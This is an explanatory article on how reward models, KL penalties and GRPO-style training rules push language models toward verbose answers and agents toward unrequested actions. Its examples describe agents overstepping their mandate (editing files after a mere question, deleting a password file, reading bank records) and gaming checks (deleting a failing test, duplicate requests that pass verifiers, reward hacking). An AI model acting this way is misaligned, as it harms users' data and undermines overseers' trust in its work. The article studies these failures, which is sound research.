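# How reward design in language model training induces verbosity and unrequested action

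## How language models are rewarded, and what counts as too much

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies turn them into assistants partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a numerical score (the reward) for each one, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score stands in for what the developers want. If it rises with longer text or finished tasks and doesn't penalize excess, a model can learn to write more than is useful and do more than the user asked.

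For example, someone might ask a chatbot what year the Suez Canal opened. The answer is 1869, but the chatbot could write a page that gives the year, then adds a paragraph on Ferdinand de Lesseps, a list of the canal's dimensions, a note on world trade and an offer to discuss the crisis of 1956. The information is all true, but the person has to find the year among details they didn't ask for.

In the other case, a programmer is working with a coding agent, a model that can run commands and change files. The programmer asks "why is this slow?" about a function that loads customer records. The agent finds the cause, a database query that runs once per customer. It then rewrites the query, changes two other files that depended on the old version, and reports that the function is now fast. The fix may well be good, but the programmer only asked a question, perhaps because a colleague was already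 rewriting the function. The programmer now has three changed files to review or undo.

### Training, in the order it happens

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network with random settings to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. This stage weights every token equally, whatever its quality, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The resulting model can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given one question, it may well write five more, as if continuing a list on a web page.

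Next comes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers to sample requests and train the model to reproduce them. The model still predicts the next token, with every token weighted equally, but now on hand-picked text. Although nothing has scored an answer for its length yet, the model learns length from the examples. If they run to four paragraphs, its own answers will tend to as well.

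Reinforcement learning is the last stage of training. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training rule makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, this stage differs from the earlier ones only in the weight on each token, which was 1 and now depends on the reward.

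### Rewards from comparisons

Most people can pick the better of two condolence letters, though nobody can write a program that recognizes a good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this ability to compare. In OpenAI's version, the fine-tuned model writes four to nine answers to a prompt, and labelers rank them from best to worst. Every pair of answers in a ranking counts as a comparison, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give thirty-six. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer in each pair the labelers preferred. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

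The standard way to fit it goes back to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that each item *i* has a hidden strength *p*, always positive, which one can also write as the exponential of an ordinary score *r*. The probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* is then

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \qquad p_i = e^{r_i}.$$

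Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. Exponentiating the scores gives strengths of about 7.39 and 2.72, so the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 percent, because only the difference counts. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice, which is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. Over many thousands of pairs, training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The labels record which answer was chosen but not why, so the reward model learns whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. If the chosen answers tend to be longer, it can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

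A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles the text it learned from, and an unrestrained policy can drift into odd outputs that happen to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the starting model. This is called the KL penalty because it uses Kullback and Leibler's measure of distance between probability distributions. For a single answer, the penalty is a strength β times the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become. It is 0.69β for an answer twice as probable as before and 6.9β for one a thousand times as probable. A large β keeps the policy near the starting model. Averaged over answers, the penalty grows with distance in any direction, so it applies to drift toward short answers as well as long ones. Some recent training recipes omit the penalty, and Wang and colleagues list those for the open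 model OLMo 3 and Mistral's Magistral among them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy can still learn whatever the comparisons favor.

### Rewards from a checker

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether the work is correct. An outcome reward depends only on the end result. It is typically 1 if the final answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way in 2025, starting directly from a pretrained model and rewarding only correct answers and the required format. It avoided learned reward models because it feared the policy would exploit them.

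DeepSeek trained the full DeepSeek-R1 by alternating imitation and reinforcement learning. The model imitated long worked solutions, went through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, and then imitated about 800,000 samples. The last stage was reinforcement learning on all kinds of requests, which again used reward models for helpfulness and safety. A single model can therefore show the effects of both rule-based rewards and reward models, and an outsider has trouble telling which produced a given habit.

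A raw score is a poor training signal by itself, because nearly every attempt at an easy problem earns a 1. A more useful measure is the advantage, the difference between an attempt's score and the policy's usual score. Older methods trained an extra network, the critic, to estimate the usual score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses a plain average instead, which saves the memory a critic needs, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. GRPO samples several outputs for one prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts is correct, the mean is 0.25, the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that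 prompt's rewards.

GRPO assigns an output's advantage to every token in it, so a sentence that solved the problem and one that restated it for the third time get the same credit. For an agent, the output is a whole run of commands, scored at the end. If the tests pass, the edit that fixed the bug and an unrequested cleanup of a neighboring file both become more probable. Over many samples, the effects on material that doesn't affect the score should roughly cancel, since it also appears in failed attempts, but such a reward does nothing to discourage it.

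### Verbosity

Excess is harder to measure than length. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call a response verbose if fewer tokens could carry the same meaning. Under this definition, the page on the Suez Canal might not count as verbose, since each sentence in it adds a fact. The researchers avoided this difficulty by choosing questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, telling the models to be concise, and counting any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

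*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) sets a minimal sufficient answer for each prompt, the shortest reply that is still correct and clear, and counts how many characters a model's response runs beyond it. The minimal answer to the canal question has 4 characters, so a response of 1,800 has an excess of 1,796. This measure catches excess that the compression test misses, but it works only where a minimal answer exists, and a question about the causes of the First World War has none. The paper's prompts are limited to single facts, one-line commands and inputs too vague to answer, such as the bare word "help".

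Verbosity is length that adds nothing the reader needs. A long answer is not verbose if the question calls for one, so a rise in average length during training does not by itself show that verbosity rose.

### Mandate and unrequested action

Counting is an even worse way to judge excess in agents, because a task may need a hundred commands. An agent's actions should instead be judged against its mandate, which is the range of actions a reasonable user would think they had authorized. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, derive the mandate from the literal request, any stated limits, any permissive phrases ("clean it up while you're in there") and whatever the user approved earlier in the session. For example, "fix the build" authorizes more actions than "fix this test". An unrequested action is one that the agent takes in pursuit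 of the user's own task but that falls outside the mandate. Several papers call such actions overeager.

In doubtful cases, Lim and Neo ask whether the task strictly required the action, whether it would surprise or annoy a reasonable user, and whether it crossed an explicit limit. For example, explaining why a function is slow does not require editing it, and a user who asked only for an explanation would be surprised to find three changed files. A flawless unauthorized change gets the same grade as a botched one of the same kind. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, an agent must likewise keep to the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and should ask for a wider scope if it needs one. The *Model Spec* also counts generated text as a possible side effect, because it can use up the user's time and money. Verbosity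 is therefore related to unrequested action, though milder.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, offer a narrower definition that a program can apply. With *A* for the set of actions the prompt authorizes, openly or by implication, an action *op* is overeager when

$$op \notin A \;\land\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\lor\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right).$$

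An action counts as overreach if it falls outside *A* and either changes something on the machine or reads from a listed sensitive location, such as the folder that holds login keys. Looking through ordinary files does not count, nor does an intention that the agent never carries out. In the running example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent deletes the trash along with an old file that holds the only copy of a live system's passwords. The agent completed the tidying but also overreached. *SNARE* (2026), a later testing method that borrows this definition, therefore records completion and overreach separately. An outcome reward for the tidying would measure only completion.

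The same idea applies to agents that don't work with code. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a scripted day of errands in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the stated goals. For example, the agent phoned the airport when nobody had asked for a call and read the user's bank activity to help with a travel budget, both of which might look useful.

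The boundary of what counts as too much is still unclear. A human annotator checked ten of Lim and Neo's automated verdicts on agents that had only been asked questions, and disagreed with three. In all three cases, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the annotator did not think worth counting.

An unrequested action is one the user did not authorize, so it differs from an error. An agent that names the wrong cause for the slowness has done an authorized task badly. Misreading a request can lead to either. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a desktop clean-up and the assistant deletes every file. Even if the assistant misunderstood, this is an unrequested action because the user did not authorize the deletion. Third-party attacks and scheming are separate problems, because an overeager agent is still trying to do the user's task. An agent that obeys a web page's hidden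 instruction to forward the user's mail serves the attacker's purpose, and a scheming model works toward a hidden goal at odds with the user's.

### How excess gets into the reward

Developers seldom reward length on purpose. The rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero covered accuracy and format, and Wang and colleagues note that some training recipes penalize length. Length usually gets rewarded because it correlates with what developers do reward. Borisov and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, describe reward models that had learned to score longer answers higher even where the extra text did not help. A detail of the training rule can also favor length. GRPO in its original form divides each output's contribution by its length, and the OLMo 3 team changed this division to remove a length bias. Unrequested action can arise more easily, because a test suite that checks whether a bug is gone usually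 doesn't check what else the agent changed.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned a boat-racing game in which points came from hitting targets along the course, not from finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three reappearing targets forever. It scored about 20 percent higher than human players while catching fire, ramming other boats and never completing the race. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A policy that pads its answers because the reward model scores padding highly is also reward hacking. A policy that grows wordy because of how the training rule divides by length is not, since the extra words earn it no extra reward. Unrequested action is sometimes reward hacking, as when an agent deletes a failing test to game the score.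 An agent that fixes the bug and then reorganizes the folder is not reward hacking, because it has done the job it was given.

### Four kinds of evidence

Examples of wordy chatbots and agents that take unrequested actions are easy to find, but it is harder to show that the reward led to this behavior. The available evidence varies in how strongly it supports that link.

Researchers can use the formulas for the reward and the update to derive which outputs training makes more probable. This theoretical work can establish that an incentive exists, but an experiment is needed to measure how strong it is in a real run, where a KL penalty and a mixture of data push the model in other directions. In a training experiment, researchers change one part of the reward, hold the rest fixed and compare the resulting policies. These experiments provide the most direct evidence linking a behavior to a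 reward, though researchers outside the large companies mostly work with models far smaller than the commercial ones.

Tests of finished agents put a released model into a prepared situation and count what it does. They can compare models or harnesses (the software that gives a model tools, instructions and permission rules). They provide little evidence about causes, because two released models differ in size, data, reward and much else at once. Capable models also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently, which led Lim and Neo to build their test from real coding sessions.

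Observing deployed systems shows how they behave when real work is at stake, including in ways nobody thought to test for. Anthropic and OpenAI have found cases by monitoring their own internal traffic, which outsiders cannot inspect. Here too, explanations of the cause are mostly guesses. Moonshot AI reported that its model Kimi K3 is sometimes excessively proactive and suggested that training on long tasks may be responsible. This is plausible, but testing it would require training a second Kimi K3 without the long tasks.

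## What the training objectives favor on paper

The formulas are enough to settle some questions about cause without a second training run. The calculations here cover a reward that rises with length, a training rule that divides by length, and a reward that depends only on the end result. The examples use invented numbers small enough to check by hand.

### A reward that rises with length

RLHF looks for a policy that earns a high reward while staying near the starting model. For a prompt *x* and possible answers *y*, training maximizes

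$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big),$$

where π is the policy, π_ref the starting model, *R* the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy, π*, multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by the exponential of the reward divided by β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives a short proof. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − *R*/β. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this average into the KL distance between π and π*, plus a term that doesn't depend on π. The KL distance reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical,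 so π* is the best policy. The proof holds for any reward, including one that favors length by accident.

Suppose two explanations of how a canal lock works are equally good, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. One is twice as long, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher only because of its length. The starting probabilities cancel, so the odds in favor of the longer answer are exp(0.5/β). At β = 0.1 the odds are about 148 to 1, so the trained policy picks the longer of the two 99.3 percent of the time. At β = 0.5 they are about 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent.

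In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that labelers have a mild preference for the longer answer and would choose it 62 percent of the time. A policy trained with β = 1 would also write the longer answer 62 percent of the time. Any smaller β exaggerates the preference, because the policy's odds are the labelers' odds raised to the power 1/β. With a small enough β, the policy would write the longer answer almost every time.

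In the formula, a starting model that favors short answers and a higher β both limit length. If the starting model wrote one long version for every hundred short ones, training at β = 0.1 would bring the odds to about 1.5 to 1, while at β = 0.5 the long version would stay rare, at about 1 to 37. Quality also counts, but only as another term in the sum. If the longer answer is worse and loses 0.3, it still comes out 0.2 ahead. At β = 0.1, that gives odds of about 7 to 1 if the starting model wrote both versions equally often.

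Real answers come in many lengths. Suppose lengths under the starting model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each extra token adds *a* to the reward, and nothing else in the reward depends on length. The best policy's lengths then follow the same curve, moved up by *a*σ²/β tokens. With a standard deviation of 100 tokens, 0.1 of reward per 100 tokens and β = 0.1, the average answer grows by 100 tokens. Halving the standard deviation reduces that growth to 25 tokens, so the effect depends on how much the starting model's answers vary in length as well as on the reward.

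Reward has no fixed unit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying the reward by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies, so testing a reward model's rankings can't show how long the policy's answers will be.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. Taking 0.5 off the reward for the longer explanation of the canal lock makes the two explanations equally likely again. But the exponent still includes whatever else the reward model favors, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that the pressure then moves to features that tend to accompany length, such as a confident tone.

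At the other extreme, developers can make β very small or drop the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model. Without the penalty, the objective favors always giving the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead, and only the end of training limits how far the policy moves.

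### A training rule that divides by length

Training can favor some lengths even when the reward is neutral about length. GRPO samples *G* outputs for a prompt, and in its original form, leaving out the KL penalty, it maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{m_{i,1}+m_{i,2}+\dots+m_{i,|o_i|}}{|o_i|}\right],\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\Big(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big).$$

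Here *m* is the contribution of a single token, |*o_i*| is the number of tokens in output *i*, and Â_i is the output's advantage. The ratio *w* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, so it starts at 1. The clip function stops a token from contributing once its probability has moved by about ε in the direction training was pushing it. At the first update, *w* is still 1, so each token has a weight of Â_i/|*o_i*|.

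GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length in tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 therefore carries −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000, so training pushes down ten times less hard on each token of the longer answer. Among right answers with an advantage of +1, the shorter one is favored, at +0.01 per token against +0.001. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by the same constant whatever the length. With a constant of 1,000, each token carries −0.001 in both wrong answers and +0.001 in both right ones.

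| Output | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |

The token weights in each GRPO answer add up to 1 or −1 whatever its length, but they still affect whether an answer stops or continues. Suppose a solution will fail the check whether it stops at 100 tokens or runs to 1,000. GRPO penalizes stopping with a weight of 0.01 and continuing with a weight of 0.001. Because the probabilities of the two options add up to 1, continuing becomes more likely. If the solution will pass either way, the signs flip and stopping becomes more likely. Dr. GRPO gives the two options equal weights in both cases, so neither becomes more likely.

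This effect depends on whether the answer's correctness is already mostly determined. At the start of a solution, a short approach and a long one may succeed equally often. The positive and negative weights then cancel for each approach, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. The formula predicts that wrong answers will get longer and right ones will get shorter, which is a narrower effect than a general increase in length.

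Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, split the GRPO objective into a sum over right answers and a sum over wrong ones. They argue more broadly that responses grow during training mainly because GRPO spreads one advantage evenly over all tokens and then divides by length. Their split does show a push toward shorter right answers and another toward longer wrong ones, but the algebra alone doesn't show which is larger. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, expect that to depend on the policy's accuracy, with high accuracy shortening answers and low accuracy lengthening them. They also separate this bias from growth that the reward itself causes. If longer solutions are more often correct, length rises for good reason under any training rule.

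Dr. GRPO removes a further division, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(m_{i,1}+m_{i,2}+\dots+m_{i,|o_i|}\big)\right],\qquad \text{now with}\ \hat{A}_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R),$$

up to the constant. The standard deviation has nothing to do with length, but it changes how much a rare success counts. If one output in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.65, and if four succeed, each gets 1. Without the division the figures are 0.875 and 0.5, so the gap between rare and common successes narrows. When an agent succeeds at a hard task only by doing more than the user asked, GRPO gives that run the same extra weight as any other rare success.

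The bias also appears in implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends. Liu, Chen and colleagues examined five open-source implementations and found that all of them divide by response length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length. If so, a length preference got into several training programs without anyone choosing it. In the researchers' own runs, removing the division from GRPO kept wrong answers considerably shorter.

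Another descendant of GRPO can push the other way. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) comes from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that since the reward is for a whole output, the training rule should also treat the output as one unit. They replace the separate token ratios with a single ratio *s* and maximize

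$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)\right],\qquad s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i|x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

Here *y_i* is output *i*, π_θ is the current policy and π_old is the version that produced the samples. The exponent puts outputs of different lengths on one scale. If every token becomes 0.1 percent more probable, a 100-token output becomes about 1.1 times as probable and a 1,000-token output about 2.7 times, but *s* is 1.001 for both. Length still affects the gradient, because differentiating *s* brings the exponent down as a factor, so each token again carries a weight of about Â_i/|*y_i*|.

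Unlike GRPO, GSPO clips whole outputs. In one set of runs, Zheng and colleagues let *s* fall 0.0003 below 1 or rise 0.0004 above it, and GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as large a share of tokens as GRPO did. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that this lopsided range drops more wrong outputs than right ones, since there is less room below 1 than above it. For example, a group might have four right outputs with advantages of +1 and four wrong ones with −1. If clipping drops one right output and three wrong ones, three pushes toward brevity in right answers remain, against one push toward length in wrong answers, so the policy becomes terser. When Liu, Yin and colleagues compared the two methods on a model that reads images and text, GSPO shortened responses while GRPO lengthened them. Their remedy multiplies each output's term by its length, which cancels the hidden division.

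### A reward that ignores the path

An outcome reward scores only the result, so it doesn't account for unneeded actions an agent takes along the way. Some checks do test for side effects. In software specifications, the postcondition is the requested change, and the frame condition is the requirement that nothing else change. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether the automatic checkers of two agent benchmarks enforce both. One AppWorld task asks the agent to request money from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. Abrich added a duplicate of the last one, and the run still passed because no test counted the requests.

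Across both benchmarks, every incorrect run that Abrich confirmed as passing the checkers contained an unrequested change, and none had missing work or wrong values. Abrich designed the altered runs after reading the checkers' code, so this pattern partly reflects where Abrich searched. A run with a duplicate receives the same reward as the correct run, so, as Abrich notes, the reward neither pushes a policy toward duplicates nor corrects a policy that produces them.

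A reward that ignores extra actions starts to favor them when an action can fail without the agent knowing. Suppose a payment request goes through 90 percent of the time and the app gives no confirmation. An agent that sends one request to a coworker gets an average reward of 0.9. An agent that always sends two gets 0.99, but the coworker receives both requests in 81 percent of runs. Similarly, a coding agent can raise its expected reward by editing a neighboring file in case the tests depend on it.

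Sometimes the reward favors overreach even when nothing is uncertain. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, defines such a conflict by two conditions. Let τ stand for one complete run, *C* for the runs that respect the user's stated limits, and *V* for the task reward minus a fixed baseline. Then

$$\exists\,\tau_c \in C:\ V(\tau_c) \ge 0, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\tau \in C} V(\tau) < \max_{\tau \notin C} V(\tau).$$

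Under this condition, the agent can complete the basic task within the limits, but at least one run outside them scores higher than every run inside. A compliant solution must exist because otherwise the agent could finish only by overreaching, and penalizing overreach could only teach it to give up.

In one of Shen's environments, an agent completes computing jobs, partly on local machines and partly through an outside service, with an allowance for a limited number of requests to the service. Requests beyond the allowance still go through and finish jobs. The reward counts finished jobs correctly, unlike the points earned by the boat that circled the lagoon, which measured the wrong thing. The extra work in Shen's environment is real, but the user didn't authorize it.

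Shen's remedy subtracts a fixed penalty λ from any run that breaks a limit. If *V_c*\* is the best score within the limits and *V_s*\* the best score outside them, the compliant run is the better one exactly when

$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*.$$

Suppose the best compliant run scores 0.7 and the best violating run scores 1.0 before a penalty λ is subtracted. The compliant run scores higher only if λ exceeds 0.3. With a penalty of 0.2, the violating run still leads at 0.8, and with a penalty of 0.4, it falls behind at 0.6. The 0.3 threshold assumes that the checker catches every violation. If it caught only half of them, the average deduction would be λ/2, and λ would have to exceed 0.6. The penalty is also the same however many violations a run commits, so after one request too many, fifty more don't lower the score further. Shen used λ = 1 in training and found that a small model trained without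 the penalty learned to break limits stated in its instructions.

Many users never state a limit, so the agent has to work out what they meant. Suppose a user writes "update Anna's number" and supplies a new one, but Anna's entry has both a mobile number and an office number. Given what the agent can see, there is a 60 percent chance that the user means the mobile and a 40 percent chance that they mean the office line. The reward is 1 if the intended number ends up correct and 0 otherwise, so changing the mobile number earns 0.6 on average. In an environment with no simulated user to reply, asking "which one?" ends the episode with a score of 0, so the reward strongly favors guessing.

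A penalty for wrong guesses can change this. With a penalty *c*, guessing earns 0.6 − 0.4*c*, which falls below zero only when *c* exceeds 1.5. Training therefore favors acting over asking unless a wrong guess loses more than 1.5 times what a right one earns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this to factual questions. If a system should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1.5 at *t* = 0.6. The paper proves that with no penalty, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the system's beliefs. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know," including SWE-bench, which scores a software fix by whether it passes the tests.

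*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that, for models that learn when to abstain, a fixed penalty for errors sets a fixed confidence threshold. This matters more for agents, because a penalty of 1.5 sets the threshold at 60 percent whether the agent is fixing a typo or wiping a disk.

If the conversation continues after the question, the user replies, the agent changes the right number, and the run earns 0.9 after a 0.1 deduction for the interruption. Asking now scores higher than guessing, which earns 0.6, even though wrong guesses carry no penalty. Only what happens after a question has changed; actions are scored as before. If the user's meaning were 95 percent clear, acting would again score higher, as it should.

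Acting can also be the better choice when mistakes are easy to fix. If the user notices a wrong guess and has it corrected, and the correction deducts 0.2 from the reward, guessing earns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that values a question by how much the answer should improve the outcome. It also found that asking is not always efficient when users can easily correct the agent afterwards. A reward that favored questions in general would lead models to ask too many.

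The agent can also overwrite both numbers. This erases Anna's other number, which was correct, but a checker that tests only the number the user meant will pass the run every time. Overwriting both therefore earns 1.0, more than either guessing or asking. Rewarding questions doesn't remove this option, because the checker still doesn't test whether the agent left everything else unchanged.

### What words and actions have in common

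The learned reward and the outcome reward both depend on something that more output can increase, and neither penalizes unnecessary output. The expected score can be written as *S*(*n*) − κ*n*, where *n* is the amount of output in tokens or actions, *S* is the expected reward before any penalty, and κ is the penalty per unit. Another unit raises the score whenever it increases *S* by more than κ. If κ is zero, any increase is enough, so the objective favors adding a paragraph that raises the chance of a good grade by a tenth of a percent, or an edit that raises the chance of passing the tests by the same amount.

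Dividing by length fits this pattern only loosely, since it reduces the penalty on each token of a longer failed output but doesn't reward length itself. It also applies to agents, because a run counts as one long output. In a failed run of 20,000 tokens with an advantage of −1, each token receives −0.00005, including the tokens of any needless deletion.

Extra actions differ from extra words in several ways, and Anna's entry shows the main one. If the user had asked "what is Anna's number?", giving both numbers would have been a sensible answer to a vague question, and the user could have ignored the extra line. Overwriting both numbers also covers both possibilities, but it destroys information. An unneeded action stays in effect until someone finds and reverses it, if that is possible, whereas a reader can simply skip unneeded text.

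Padding is useless whoever asked the question, but whether an agent's action is excessive depends on what the user has permitted. In Shen's environments, the same run with the same reward is compliant if the user has granted a larger allowance and a violation if not, so the run alone does not settle whether it was excessive. A penalty per unit, which is at least a crude remedy for long answers, therefore works badly for agents. It would penalize every large task and hardly discourage the single command that deletes the wrong folder. Agents need a check on whether they stay within the limits the user has set.

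Scoring also differs between the two kinds of excess. A reward model scores the whole answer, including any padding, so padding can itself earn reward, though in principle people could train the reward model to penalize it. A test suite usually doesn't check for unrequested changes to neighboring files, so those changes mostly go unscored and earn reward only when they happen to help with the task.

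### What the formulas leave out

The formula for π* assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. Actual networks can't represent every distribution, and developers stop training early. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that when β is small and the ideal policy is out of reach, training tends to settle on a few high-scoring outputs instead. The objective therefore pushes the policy toward the ratio of 148 to 1, but a real run may stop well short of it or end up somewhere else. The GRPO arithmetic describes the first update after sampling, but it is of little use for predicting the thousandth, because the policy's accuracy and typical lengths have changed by then.

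All of these calculations also take the reward as given. They show what follows if a reward model adds 0.5 for length, but whether it does, and whether the extra length is padding or useful detail, depends on the particular model and data. The calculations don't predict how a habit carries over to new settings either. A policy trained where nobody checked the neighboring files may or may not change them for a user who would mind.

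In practice, training can reinforce only what the policy already does at least occasionally. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) proposes a reward for informative questions but acknowledges that it gives no signal when none of the sampled attempts contains a question. A policy that never asks will therefore not learn to ask, even if asking would earn a reward of 0.9 against 0.6 for not asking.

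*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) quantifies this condition. The study trained a small model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges, some of which accept worthless answers such as a lone opening bracket. It defined the exposure of each kind of worthless answer as the rate at which the policy produced it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. With 256 samples per training step, an answer that the policy produces 1 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time earns a reward about 1.5 times per step. In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, the first kind of worthless answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, while the kind that the judge accepted most readily came first in only 6.

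A loophole in the reward can go unused if the model rarely produces answers that exploit it. The original model produced such answers only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts, so the researchers first had to fine-tune it to produce them. In the main runs, no trick that started below about 1.9 rewarded samples per step took hold within the 300 steps of training.

A reward that favors length can reinforce longer answers from the first training step, because any model's answers to the same question vary in length. Training can reward an agent for going beyond its instructions only after the agent has done so, and how often that happens depends on the starting model and the tasks.

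## Experiments with rewards learned from preferences

To find out whether real reward models give a bonus for length, researchers have measured length at each stage of RLHF: in the comparisons people or models make, in the reward model's scores, and in the policy's answers after training.

### Longer answers in the comparisons

In public datasets of comparisons, the longer answer usually wins slightly more often than the shorter one. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found that the longer answer won 58 percent of test pairs from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found that people had a consistent but modest preference for longer answers.

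Such percentages don't show whether people like length itself or what longer answers contain. A longer reply about a medicine may win because it mentions a dangerous interaction that the short one leaves out. One way to investigate is to make the worse answer longer and ask the same people again, as *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did with practicing lawyers.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Choosing the longer document would have matched the intended ranking in 99.3 percent of comparisons, while lawyers matched it in 66.9 percent. The researchers then kept each excellent document and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. If the excellent document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. Twelve lawyers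 who had judged the original pairs judged 300 of the altered ones. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3 percent in the original pairs to 43.7 percent in the altered ones.

A simple model splits the excellent documents' original lead into *Q* points for quality and *L* points for length. If lengthening the weaker document only reverses the sign of *L*, then

$$50 + Q + L = 70.3, \qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7,$$

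which gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. Length then accounts for about two thirds of the lead, although the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 44 to 94 percent. Yang and colleagues caution that this is not a pure measure of bias, because the longer version of a weak document may contain more useful analysis. The size of the difference seemed to matter less than its direction. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better document 64 percent of the time when the two were within 337 words of each other, and 66 percent of the time when they were at least 962 words apart.

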